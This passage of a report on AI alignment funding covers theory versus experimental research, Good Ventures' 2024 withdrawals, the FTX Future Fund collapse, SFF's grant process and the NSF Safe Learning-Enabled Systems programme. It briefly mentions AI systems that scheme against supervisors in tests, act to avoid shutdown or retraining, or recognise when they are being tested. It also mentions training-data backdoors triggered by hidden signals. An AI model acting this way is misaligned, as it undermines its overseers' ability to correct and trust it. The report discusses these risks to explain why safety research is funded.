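A second argument for theory, which Dalrymple made at ARIA, is that tests can find dangers but cannot show that none remain. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose leaders include cryptographers, agree. They want to define safety precisely and then design systems that meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secure communication. However, it may be much harder to say what a superintelligent AI must not do than what an attacker must not learn, which cryptographers could state fairly clearly.

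Critics also worry about Open Philanthropy's influence on the field. Some researchers who would prefer to do theory take experimental jobs because those are the jobs available, and a few have reportedly burned out doing work they thought would not matter. Other donors may assume that such a large funder already covers technical research and put their money elsewhere. These claims are plausible, but the evidence for them is a handful of anecdotes.

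The harshest critics think the grants may do more harm than good. Methods that make AI more obedient also make it more useful, so they could speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to align. To reach this conclusion, critics must also believe that current methods will fail on much more capable AI and that companies would not have developed those methods anyway. Someone who rejects either belief can agree that theory deserves more money without thinking the experiments are harmful.

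### The case for experiments

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, no AI system could hold a conversation, write software and scheme against its supervisors in a test, so researchers had to reason about such systems in the abstract. Now they can observe some of the behaviour they feared. By 2025, Open Philanthropy could point to AI systems that sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. Alignment researchers have good reason to take this evidence into account.

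Experiments also expose mistakes quickly. A team that thinks it has removed a hidden behaviour from a model can invite another team to try to bring it back, whereas a theorist can pursue an unhelpful definition for ten years without making a mathematical error. This advantage weakens as the systems that matter become less like those in the laboratory. Open Philanthropy itself warned that a safeguard that catches every attempt at sabotage by today's AI may fail against one that can recognise when it is being tested.

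A more basic objection is that a simple theory of intelligence may not exist. Minds might be too complicated for anything like Newton's laws, and any theory simple enough to work with would then leave out the features that matter. Supporters of theory answer that motion also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and that very few people have seriously looked for a comparable theory of intelligence. But some of the people who helped develop the mathematics of idealised agents now see little connection between it and the AI that companies are building.

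Defenders of the funders add that few strong theory proposals arrive. This may well be true, but Open Philanthropy has not published its applications by topic, and its advice to choose another area would have reduced the number. Suppose the best idea of 30 out of 100 potential applicants is theoretical, and 20 of those 30 could also propose an acceptable experiment. If those 20 follow the advice, only ten theory proposals arrive. Staff could then honestly report that theory makes up a tenth of applications, although 30% of applicants would have preferred to work on it.

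A funder could find out by inviting theory proposals without a warning and having experienced theorists judge them. If most were poor, defenders of the move towards empirical machine learning would have a much stronger case.

### What has drifted?

"Drift" towards empirical research could mean that a funder's stated criteria changed, that theory's share of the money fell, or that theory received fewer dollars. The evidence differs for each.

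Open Philanthropy's funding criteria moved towards experiments at first. It gave MIRI general support for work with little connection to neural networks, but in 2021 it limited its call for proposals to deep learning. The comparison is imperfect because the MIRI grants supported an organisation, while the call supported separate projects. By 2025 the criteria had moved slightly back. Open Philanthropy named theoretical and conceptual areas that were missing from the 2021 call, though it discouraged applications to some of them.

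Nobody has published consistent figures over time for theory's share of philanthropic alignment funding, so that share could have risen or fallen since 2020. The 2024 count covers one incomplete year and mainly measures evaluations. For 2026, Resolution's grant could be as much as 16 percent of a $1 billion total, but Resolution has not said how it will divide the money between theory and experiments.

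Theory funding has probably risen in dollar terms, at least since 2024. If only a third of Resolution's base grant pays for theory, that is $36 million, more than the 2024 count's total for all technical research, although the grant may last several years. Theory's share of funding could still have fallen. If theory had received 10 percent of the $168 million committed in 2024 and 5 percent of $1 billion in 2026, its share would have halved while its funding rose from about $17 million to $50 million.

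More money for theory would not necessarily help the people the earlier funding calls left out. Resolution seeks large teams that work closely together, use a lot of computing power and move fast. A mathematician who needs five uninterrupted years to work on a definition of agency might find the new theory funding almost as unsuitable as a call for deep learning experiments.

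## Good Ventures' withdrawals and the accountability of funders with one or two donors

A mathematician who needs five uninterrupted years depends on a donor staying interested for that long. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding several kinds of work. It told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

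Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. These sub-causes had received less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and less than 10 percent of the money in any one field. Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too quickly for its leaders to engage properly with every cause. It made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that it was probably passing up significant opportunities.

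Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for not anticipating it better. He also warned that whole fields had come to depend on one funder and that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that took up much of Good Ventures' attention.

Neither organisation published a full list of the abandoned areas. Berger gave only one example, research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Observers inferred others from grantees' accounts, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding*, contributors said the affected organisations included the research group Rethink Priorities and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support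 Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, put Good Ventures' grants through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year. If he was right, the withdrawals came to no more than $30 million a year. That is a small share of the donor's grants, but a grantee that gets 80 percent of its income from Good Ventures could lose most of its income.

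Late in 2024 Benjamin Todd, a writer who had just helped another fund choose its grants, estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. He thought groups in the areas it had stopped funding could now reach only about a quarter of the total. He estimated that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win a grant in the round he had worked on. Todd categorized most work on agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI used to do, separately. He thought Open Philanthropy had found this work not good enough, which is a scientific judgment that any review panel could have made.

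Funding became more concentrated before it began to spread out. Estimates from the summer of 2026 put Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, nearly three quarters of what the main philanthropies gave. For 2026, the same estimates imply a share of about 56 percent, or $1 billion out of $1.8 billion. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was expected to move about $350 million, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation about $250 million, up from nothing. These figures are rough, because some money is counted twice and some of Coefficient Giving's comes from donors other than Good Ventures. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, so a group that investigates the company may not regard the foundation as a substitute for Coefficient Giving.

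In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures had partly reversed its withdrawals. It was again willing to support research on the moral status of AI, and it would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. He did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Berger thought the change would make little practical difference, because Open Philanthropy by then worked with more donors.

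### The dispute over reputation

In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka argued for a less flattering explanation, that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024 and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be good and unlikely to embarrass the donor, and that its harmlessness had to be obvious because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

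The last condition could exclude far more than the donor intends. Suppose 100 proposals deserve funding and Moskovitz would object to ten of them if he looked. Staff can tell that he would accept 70, but they are unsure about the other 30 and cannot ask him. If they drop all 30, 20 projects that he would have accepted get nothing. Unfamiliar projects would suffer most, whether or not they were scientifically risky.

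The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out. Habryka also had a grievance, because Lightcone had lost its funding.

Moskovitz had already answered a similar charge in 2024. He first agreed that reputation was one of the main considerations, then withdrew the remark because he felt readers had misunderstood it. Commenters on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quote him as calling "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He argued that his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also limited, and that he could not escape responsibility for what his grantees did.

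Moskovitz gave an example of being held responsible for a grantee's unrelated work. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a San Francisco group that later supported a controversial district attorney in work unrelated to their grant. Local critics blamed the couple for the district attorney's career, although Moskovitz had not voted for him. He concluded that giving money to an independent intermediary would not protect him, because people would still trace its grants back to him.

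Moskovitz also wrote that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to defer to it by default. In 2017 Karnofsky and Tuna had been willing to defer entirely to a program officer on a tenth of the officer's grants if the possible harms were manageable. Speculative projects that only their program officer understood were the most likely to lose funding if the donors withdrew that trust.

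Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, defended the donors a few months before the podcast. He called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. He added that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned someone down were wrong, and that it often declined good projects because another funder suited them better. In the previous year, his colleagues had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks, including at some groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

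Good Ventures confirmed in its announcement that the donors had overridden their advisers' interests, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that the donors did not consider themselves the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He disputed that this had left good projects unfunded, saying his team had found few worth recommending and knew of other donors willing to fund them. Habryka doubted that the team knew most of the people who could do such work.

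The evidence in *Has your organisation lost funding* is weaker. Habryka asked an AI model to look for right-leaning American groups in a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, and concluded there were no public counterexamples to his claim. The same model classified animal advocacy and global health as left-leaning, which casts doubt on its judgments. A defender pointed to a 2021 grant to an arm of the American Conservative Union, but that grant predated the change Habryka described. Someone else replied to the accusation with "This is false" but gave no evidence.

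A summary of *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* also supports Habryka a little, because it lists "potential perception issues" among the reasons for ending payments to student organisers. However, software wrote the summary, and the payments had nothing to do with alignment research.

Neither side can show how many proposals staff dropped without asking the donors. A count of the grants that Good Ventures refused would omit these proposals, because staff do not submit those they expect it to refuse. Open Philanthropy could have published a list of the projects its staff favoured but did not recommend, with reasons, though some applicants might have objected.

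As in the attacks on NSF grants, the objections were to topics and associations rather than failed research. They could still affect alignment theory indirectly, because Lightcone also runs the Alignment Forum, where many theorists publish.

### Who can challenge a private funder

Good Ventures is a private foundation. Tuna founded and chairs it and guides the couple's giving, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning philanthropy, lists Tuna as its president and Moskovitz as its treasurer. They never hired a separate foundation staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, in an interview that they instead worked with GiveWell to set up the project that became Open Philanthropy.

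An outsider who thinks a grant decision was wrong has far fewer options here than at NSF.

| | NSF | Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A rejected applicant can ask NSF to reconsider | No right of appeal |
| Inspect | Reviews go to the applicant; the public can request funded proposals and other records | The public can read the foundation's tax return, which lists its grants but not its reasons |
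| Replace | The president and Congress can change the leadership, and voters can change both | The donors control the board |
| Sue | Applicants and grantees can challenge some unlawful decisions in court | A state attorney general can act against misuse of charitable money; a grantee may be able to enforce a signed agreement |

US law on private foundations mostly deals with whether donors use charitable money for private benefit. A foundation must pay out roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year, so one with $10 billion would have to spend about $500 million. With a few exceptions, it may not do business with its main donors or their families. It also may not pay for lobbying or election campaigns. If it makes research grants to individuals, the tax authority must approve its selection procedure in advance. If it funds a group without recognised charitable status, it must get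 reports on how the group spends the money.

None of these rules would have prevented the 2024 withdrawals. A foundation can meet the 5 percent requirement while giving nothing to alignment theory, and it can stop funding a field because its donors are tired of defending it. Most of the rules, including the duty to publish a list of grants, do not apply to donors who give personally or through an ordinary company.

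Changing Open Philanthropy's board would not have helped much either. Moskovitz pointed out that he had only a minority vote on it and offered to give that up. He argued that his influence came from the lack of other donors. He was probably right, since an independent board could have voted to recommend a grant to Lightcone but could not have made him pay for it.

Stronger legal rights do not always protect grantees better. NSF grantees could sue when the administration cancelled their awards in 2025, but a laboratory that wins a year later may already have lost its staff.

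### Reich's case for unaccountable foundations

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asks in his book *Just Giving* (2018) why a democracy should tolerate private foundations. Companies answer to customers and politicians to voters, but a foundation answers to neither. The public also helps pay for foundations, because donors get a tax deduction on money they continue to direct.

Reich nevertheless finds a use for this freedom. Companies need a return and politicians need results before the next election, so both tend to avoid experiments that may take decades or fail. Foundations can pay for those. If an experiment works, the government can adopt it on a larger scale, and voters then decide whether to keep it. Reich adds that many foundations with different tastes can support minority interests that a majority would never fund. But he argues that foundations that only do what governments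 or markets already do have a poor claim to their privileges.

Open Philanthropy's early grants to MIRI, made despite reviewers' doubts, fit this argument well, because a funder that answered to Congress would have had trouble even explaining the subject.

The events of 2024 fit it less well. Moskovitz and Tuna faced no election and had no customers to lose, but they still cared about how critics, allies and neighbours saw them. A civil servant criticised for an odd project can point to a review panel and a published procedure, whereas Moskovitz had to defend his grants personally. Because the couple had no formal accountability, they could experiment for as long as they wanted and stop when they grew tired of it.

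Reich's argument also requires the public to learn from the results. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* includes a remark by Moskovitz that critics used additional information against him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". His reaction is understandable, since he had spent days answering hostile questions he could have ignored. But if a foundation does not explain why it ended an experiment, other funders cannot tell whether the idea failed or the donor lost interest.

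The argument that there are many foundations with different tastes is weakest in AI safety, where one couple supplied more than half of the money. Still, Reich does not expect any single foundation to fund everything, and Good Ventures kept more than 95 percent of its programme. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over the work it had abandoned, making those fields less dependent on it. Tuna discussed the choice of causes with Reich in person at a Stanford event in 2025, which is listed in Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing*.

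### How funders choose and judge their staff

A foundation that outsiders cannot hold to account depends heavily on the people who recommend its grants. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview. He found essentially nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. He had also received rejections with no scores and little explanation, and he thought the funders relied on personal impressions that favoured researchers over advocates.

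His remedy was a written scoring guide. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a programme could earn, for example, up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. A funder could still overrule the total, but would have to explain why in writing.

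Funders had turned down his group, so he was not a neutral observer, but anyone can check the careers he described. His remedy is harder to transfer to alignment research because alignment theorists, unlike people who run homeless shelters, do not broadly agree on what success looks like. A scoring guide would probably reward benchmark results and publications, and so favour work that is easy to assess. Funders could address much of his complaint by giving written reasons without scores, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI in 2016.

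Numerical scores can also hide a personal judgment. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, one person investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and colleagues may add their own scores. The fund at one point approved applications that averaged above 2.9, up from thresholds of 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years. An applicant who averaged 2.4 would learn little from the score beyond the fact that it might have been enough in an earlier year.

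Habryka wants less professional grantmaking. In a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, he argued that people who only give away money lose touch with the work they judge. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff used to avoid this by researching and publishing their own ideas, but that they had since stopped. The two critics disagree about procedure, but both want grantmakers to show more of their reasoning.

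The grantmakers are also hard to judge by results, because big successes can take a long time to appear. Until then, the donor's satisfaction is the easiest measure, and staff who want to keep their jobs have reason to propose what the donor will like.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A donor can also disappear altogether. The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its head was Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, much of it for work on AI and other risks to humanity's long-term future.

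The funder delegated unusually widely. It gave about a hundred outsiders budgets that they could spend largely on their own judgment, so an applicant rejected by one could try another. This made the arrangement very tolerant of speculative research.

In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had already been paid had to worry that FTX's creditors would ask for the money back. The hundred outsiders had made the fund's decisions more varied, but their budgets all came from the same fortune.

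The collapse also hurt groups that had never applied to the fund. Afterwards, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, according to a copy of its statement on Longterm Wiki. It wanted to work out how much stricter to be, and made exceptions for urgent grants that were clearly good enough. The pause was reasonable for a funder that expected many more applicants, but it meant the two largest sources of money became unavailable at almost the same time.

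Moskovitz later wrote that he had felt the field was finally gaining other donors when FTX arrived, and that FTX's fall had renewed his worry about being the only large one. He still drew criticism, because outsiders associated him with Bankman-Fried's beliefs.

A research group is safer with several donors than with one. Suppose each donor has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, and a group closes if it loses more than half its income. A group that gets 80 percent of its money from one donor has a 23 percent chance of closing within five years. If four donors each supply 20 percent, the group closes only if at least three of them leave, and the chance of that is about 4 percent. The average amount lost is the same in both cases. The 4 percent figure assumes that donors leave independently, but a scandal or a fall in technology shares could drive several away together.

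### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides decisions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets most of its money from one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but several people make its funding decisions. It distributes far less than Coefficient Giving, but its procedure is much more favorable to projects that divide opinion.

Most applicants first need a "speculation grant", a quick award from one of a group of people who each have a small grant budget. Over 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Evaluators called recommenders then estimate how much good the first dollars would do at each organisation and how quickly the benefit of additional dollars would shrink. They discuss and revise their estimates. Software simulates how each recommender would spend a given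 budget, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a system designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. Suppose three recommenders each have $1 million to direct, and one of them ranks a $300,000 theory project first while the others would give it nothing. A panel that averaged scores would probably reject the project. Under this system, the recommender who favours it can fund it in full, as with a golden ticket, but then has $300,000 less for other projects, which should discourage careless choices.

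The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve recommenders in three groups. The six in the Main Track recommended nothing for the nonprofit behind Vanessa Kosoy's theory project at ARIA, but the three in the Freedom Track recommended $82,000. MIRI, which by then worked mainly on policy and public communication, received recommendations totaling $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track's low figure for MIRI may not reflect a low opinion, since two of the track's six recommenders were MIRI leaders and may have stood aside.

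About $1.4 million of MIRI's award was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave too. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make its grantees less dependent on him.

Tallinn still has the final say. He helps to choose the recommenders, decides how far to trust each one, sees what they would fund and can then change the amounts. In 2025 SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct between $2 million and $4 million each, but the Freedom Track directed $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Recommenders evaluated applications outside their own tracks, which explains some of the difference, but some of it must reflect whom Tallinn trusted. SFF published the amounts but not his reasons for them.

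The people who run the process can also restrict which groups it funds. In the conversation with Chen, Habryka complained that SFF had suddenly blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups in 2026, and that about 25 organisations had been counting on the money. He estimated the delayed grants at $3 million to $10 million. Habryka had helped build SFF's software but was about to launch a competitor, so he had reason to stress SFF's faults.

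*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced that competitor in July. It lets many donors use a similar process every three months, and no donor can block a grant that another wants to make. Each donor sees where the money would go before committing any of it. Moskovitz tentatively agreed to put about $5 million into the first round, although Habryka had spent two years criticising him and had called Good Ventures' grants harmful overall.

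Applicants to the new platform still depend on a few donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million on the initial list. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on the other donors contributing a total of $10 million. Without Moskovitz, those donors had offered only a little over $9 million, so if he had withdrawn and nobody had replaced him, applicants could have lost Tallinn's money as well.

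## Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: philanthropic money under NSF review

Moskovitz and Tuna have also funded a programme whose grants they could not choose or veto. In 2023 Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy joined NSF in launching Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which was to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, a quarter of the planned total. NSF chose the projects through its usual merit review, and most of its known grants are for work on robots, vehicles and other machinery.

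### What the philanthropies could do

NSF expected to make about nine awards a year in 2023 and 2024. A Foundation project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a Synergy project up to $1.5 million over four. Five Foundation and four Synergy projects at the maximum would cost $10 million, the budget for one year. US universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply, and the usual federal rules on spending and reporting covered the awards.

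NSF managed the review and made the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could "only observe". They had access to the proposals, reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and summaries of panel discussions. NSF would later share information from grantees' annual and final reports with them. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy collected experts' opinions about MIRI and gave it a grant despite their doubts. In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, Open Philanthropy could read why a panel disliked a proposal but could not save the proposal from rejection.

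The philanthropies had more opportunity to influence the programme before anyone applied. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post welcoming the call for proposals, reports that the call followed "a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support was essential. Parts of the call read like the work of people worried about alignment. NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", meaning that an AI system skilfully pursues the wrong goal. NSF also invited methods for "interpreting the internal logic of learned models", to find problems that tests of a system's outputs would miss.

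NSF's own computer scientists could have suggested both subjects, and neither NSF nor Open Philanthropy has published a record of who proposed what. Open Philanthropy probably welcomed the passage even if it did not ask for it, because interpretability was one of the four directions in its 2021 call.

Other parts of the call drew on an older engineering tradition. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that the problem was to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. The outlet compared this with the safety principles behind bridges and aeroplanes. NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings and support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

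NSF excluded research on defending AI against attackers. It also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The forum post describes the second exclusion as a ban on safety research that would greatly speed up AI progress. A commenter objected, seemingly correctly, that the wording was narrower. For example, a project that gave a model a better understanding of its own situation could make it more capable without being excluded.

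### A theory of agency under the four requirements

Suppose a mathematician wants to define what it would mean for an AI system to let people switch it off, and plans to prove theorems about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. No existing system is close enough to these agents to serve as a test. The mathematician would have had to add four sections, each under its own heading, to the usual parts of an NSF proposal.

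| Section | What NSF asked for | What the mathematician could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it | Nothing, because there is no trained system |
| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, based on mathematics or evidence, and why it is critical | A good account of why it matters, but the definition is what the project hopes to find |
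| Safety plan | The conditions under which the system is safe, and a technique for establishing how far it has the safety properties | The assumptions behind each theorem, but no way to examine a real network |
| Validation | A plan to test the technique through simulation, prototypes and actual systems | Nothing to run |

Since NSF returned incomplete proposals without review, a program officer's freedom to overrule doubtful reviewers would not have helped.

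The mathematician could have passed this check by writing something under every heading, but reviewers also had to evaluate all four sections. NSF would also automatically return a Synergy proposal that lacked an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. This condition applied only to the larger Synergy grants, so a Foundation project could perhaps have relied on simulation.

The mathematician might therefore have proposed training small agents in a simulated maze with an off switch and counting how often they learned to avoid the switch. That would have given reviewers an experiment to judge, though its results might have applied only weakly to the idealised agents in the theorems.

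These requirements excluded research that nobody could test, regardless of its chance of success. A plan to guarantee a rescue robot's safety in collapsed buildings could have met all four requirements with only a 5 percent chance of success. A proposal to prove a routine theorem about idealised agents would have left two of the headings blank, even if the proof was almost certain to succeed.

NSF accepted unusual ideas when they came with a system to test. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes a project by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania. NSF wanted "end-to-end" safety, which many researchers take to mean a guarantee for a whole system rather than its separate parts. Matni and Pappas applied the phrase to the whole process of designing a system, deploying it and redesigning it after surprises.

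Matni and Pappas planned to try their approach on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. The robot would collect most of its data walking on flat ground and learn little about safety from it, but it could learn much more from a single slip on oil. They wanted a mathematical theory of which data matter most, and Matni was "okay with losing a few robots". The project combined new theory with a good chance of visible failures, but reviewers could see how the researchers would find out whether it worked.

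### The awards

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more money and two more projects than it had planned. The average award was about $990,000. Since no Foundation project could receive more than $800,000, at least three of the 11 must have been Synergy projects.

NSF made further awards in 2024, but its archived programme page gives no total for the second round. Universities and research directories identify at least four projects:

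- **University of Illinois:** $800,000 to make language models safer, according to Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*.
- **University of New Hampshire:** $1,499,417 for robots that help older people live at home, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*.
- **Georgia Institute of Technology:** $400,000 for its part in a joint project on safe decision-making in autonomous machines, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.
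- **Purdue University:** an award to test and repair the software of autonomous vehicles, listed by CPS-VO, an online directory for research on computer-controlled machinery.

Even if Purdue received the maximum of $1.5 million, these awards would total only $4.2 million of the $10 million planned for 2024, so there were probably other awards.

The table sorts the 15 known projects by main subject, using their published summaries. Some would fit more than one row, such as a project at UCLA and Illinois that verifies the output of generative AI.

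| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 (known awards) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and their control | 6 | 3 | Princeton: software that monitors a robot and intervenes before it does harm |
| Language models and other generative AI | 2 | 1 | Harvard: mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour |
| General learning methods | 2 | 0 | Wisconsin: detecting data unlike anything in training |
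| Verification tools | 1 | 0 | Nebraska and Augusta: assessing autonomous systems in uncertain environments |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 | None |

Nine of the 15 projects concern physical machinery, and the Nebraska and Augusta project was also mainly about autonomous machines. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a new formal language for such assessments. Engineers can use a language of this kind to write requirements such as "the car stays a metre from every pedestrian until it stops" and have software check them. The researchers planned to test their methods on small-scale self-driving cars, according to a copy of the project's abstract on FindGrants, a grant-search site. NSF allowed projects to use scaled-down systems for validation.

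The New Hampshire robot is even further from alignment theory. Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche (2025), in *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, list chores such as clearing the breakfast table and turning off the stove. The robot learns skills by imitating people, but ordinary imitation doesn't teach it which movements are dangerous. This is a modest misalignment problem, and it is easy to check whether the robot has completed a chore such as turning off the stove.

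The Illinois project has a component called "Alignment Safety", a term that here means a model's answers should serve the user's objectives and, above all, avoid false or misleading information. The researchers wanted to replace slow and inconsistent human ratings with safety scores calculated automatically from a model's answers. A funder counting grants by keyword would classify this as alignment research, although it has little to do with AI systems that might hide their goals.

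Harvard's award is the best evidence that NSF would fund theory. The researchers promised rigorous mathematics about generative AI in the near and long term, along with checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. NSF was evidently willing to fund theory and research on long-term dangers, at least when the work also applied to systems already in use.

None of the 15 summaries describes a project whose main aim is interpretability, although NSF had explicitly invited such work. Perhaps few interpretability researchers applied, or they struggled to specify what safety meant for a whole system when they were studying a few parts of one network. Reviewers may have preferred other proposals. The list of winners doesn't show which of these happened, and with so few projects, the gap could partly be chance.

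For Open Philanthropy, the value of the partnership depended on how much it cared about safe machinery. Three of the 15 known projects concern generative AI. If such projects received the same share of the planned $20 million, they got about $4 million, less than Open Philanthropy's own $5 million. A donor interested only in generative AI could have funded more of that work by choosing grants itself. But methods developed for robots may also help with chatbots, and the programme may have brought in professors who would not have applied to a philanthropy.

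### What the researchers thought was missing

In February 2025 the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for SLES grantees and other safety researchers. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, the study of computer-controlled machinery, or formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification). The organisers therefore invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to broaden the discussion, and the report's conclusions are those of this wider group.

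Participants could not agree on a definition of safety. Some defined it as keeping a system within permitted states, such as never letting a drone hit the ceiling, while others stressed resistance to attack or the people who live with the system. The right definition also depends on the setting. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs care.

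NSF had asked every applicant to define safety before starting. Two years later, experts at a meeting listed defining it among the major unsolved problems. This supports the theorists' view that finding good definitions is itself research. But the participants wanted languages that could express safety requirements for particular uses, and developing those is a more practical task than defining agency in general.

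They also found weaknesses in every main way of checking a system. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantees, but it becomes impractical for large networks and often cannot express requirements about meaning, such as "do not mislead the patient". Ordinary tests prove nothing about the cases they leave out. Runtime monitors can check a system's output while it runs, but there is often no correct answer to compare that output with.

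Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they depend on assumptions about what the system will encounter and are hard to combine. Suppose a car's vision, planning and braking software each works in 99 percent of situations. All three work together in at least 97 percent, but only if driving conditions resemble those in which engineers measured the rates, so the figures may be worthless in fog. Participants feared that designing for the worst case, on the other hand, could make a system overcautious and therefore less safe.

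One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, a subject NSF had excluded from SLES. Its members worried about AI agents that use software tools or control robots, because an attacker could corrupt the agents' training data so that a hidden signal triggers harmful behaviour. They thought interpretability could help defenders, but noted that some studies used only toy examples and that only experts could use the methods.

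The summary of the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* lists representative problems for future research, none of which involves an AI system that conceals its goals. Alignment researchers at MIRI or Open Philanthropy would probably have ranked that problem near the top. The workshop's emphasis may reflect who attended as much as what NSF's reviewers liked, since people trained in control theory tend to look for safety problems they can model.

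### After the second round

SLES had only two deadlines, and NSF has archived the programme without naming a successor. The workshop's organisers still hoped for more, arguing that government should fund safety research because companies have little incentive to pay for it. The Illinois researchers had also planned to ask NSF for further support when their grant ended.

Neither NSF nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published an evaluation of the partnership. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence grant entry gives only the amount and purpose, and the workshop covered the science rather than how NSF selected projects. This is a pity, because the philanthropies could see proposals and reviews that NSF keeps confidential. They could have reported, without identifying anyone, how often they would have chosen differently and whether the disagreements were about risk, quality or subject.

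NSF has since returned to some of the same topics with different partners. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they cannot be trusted). It aims to make AI more reliable for national security. NSF developed the programme with DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and in close collaboration with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announced partners do not include Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. NSF announced that a nonprofit would run the programme from summer 2026.

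## The UK Alignment Project and its coalition of funders

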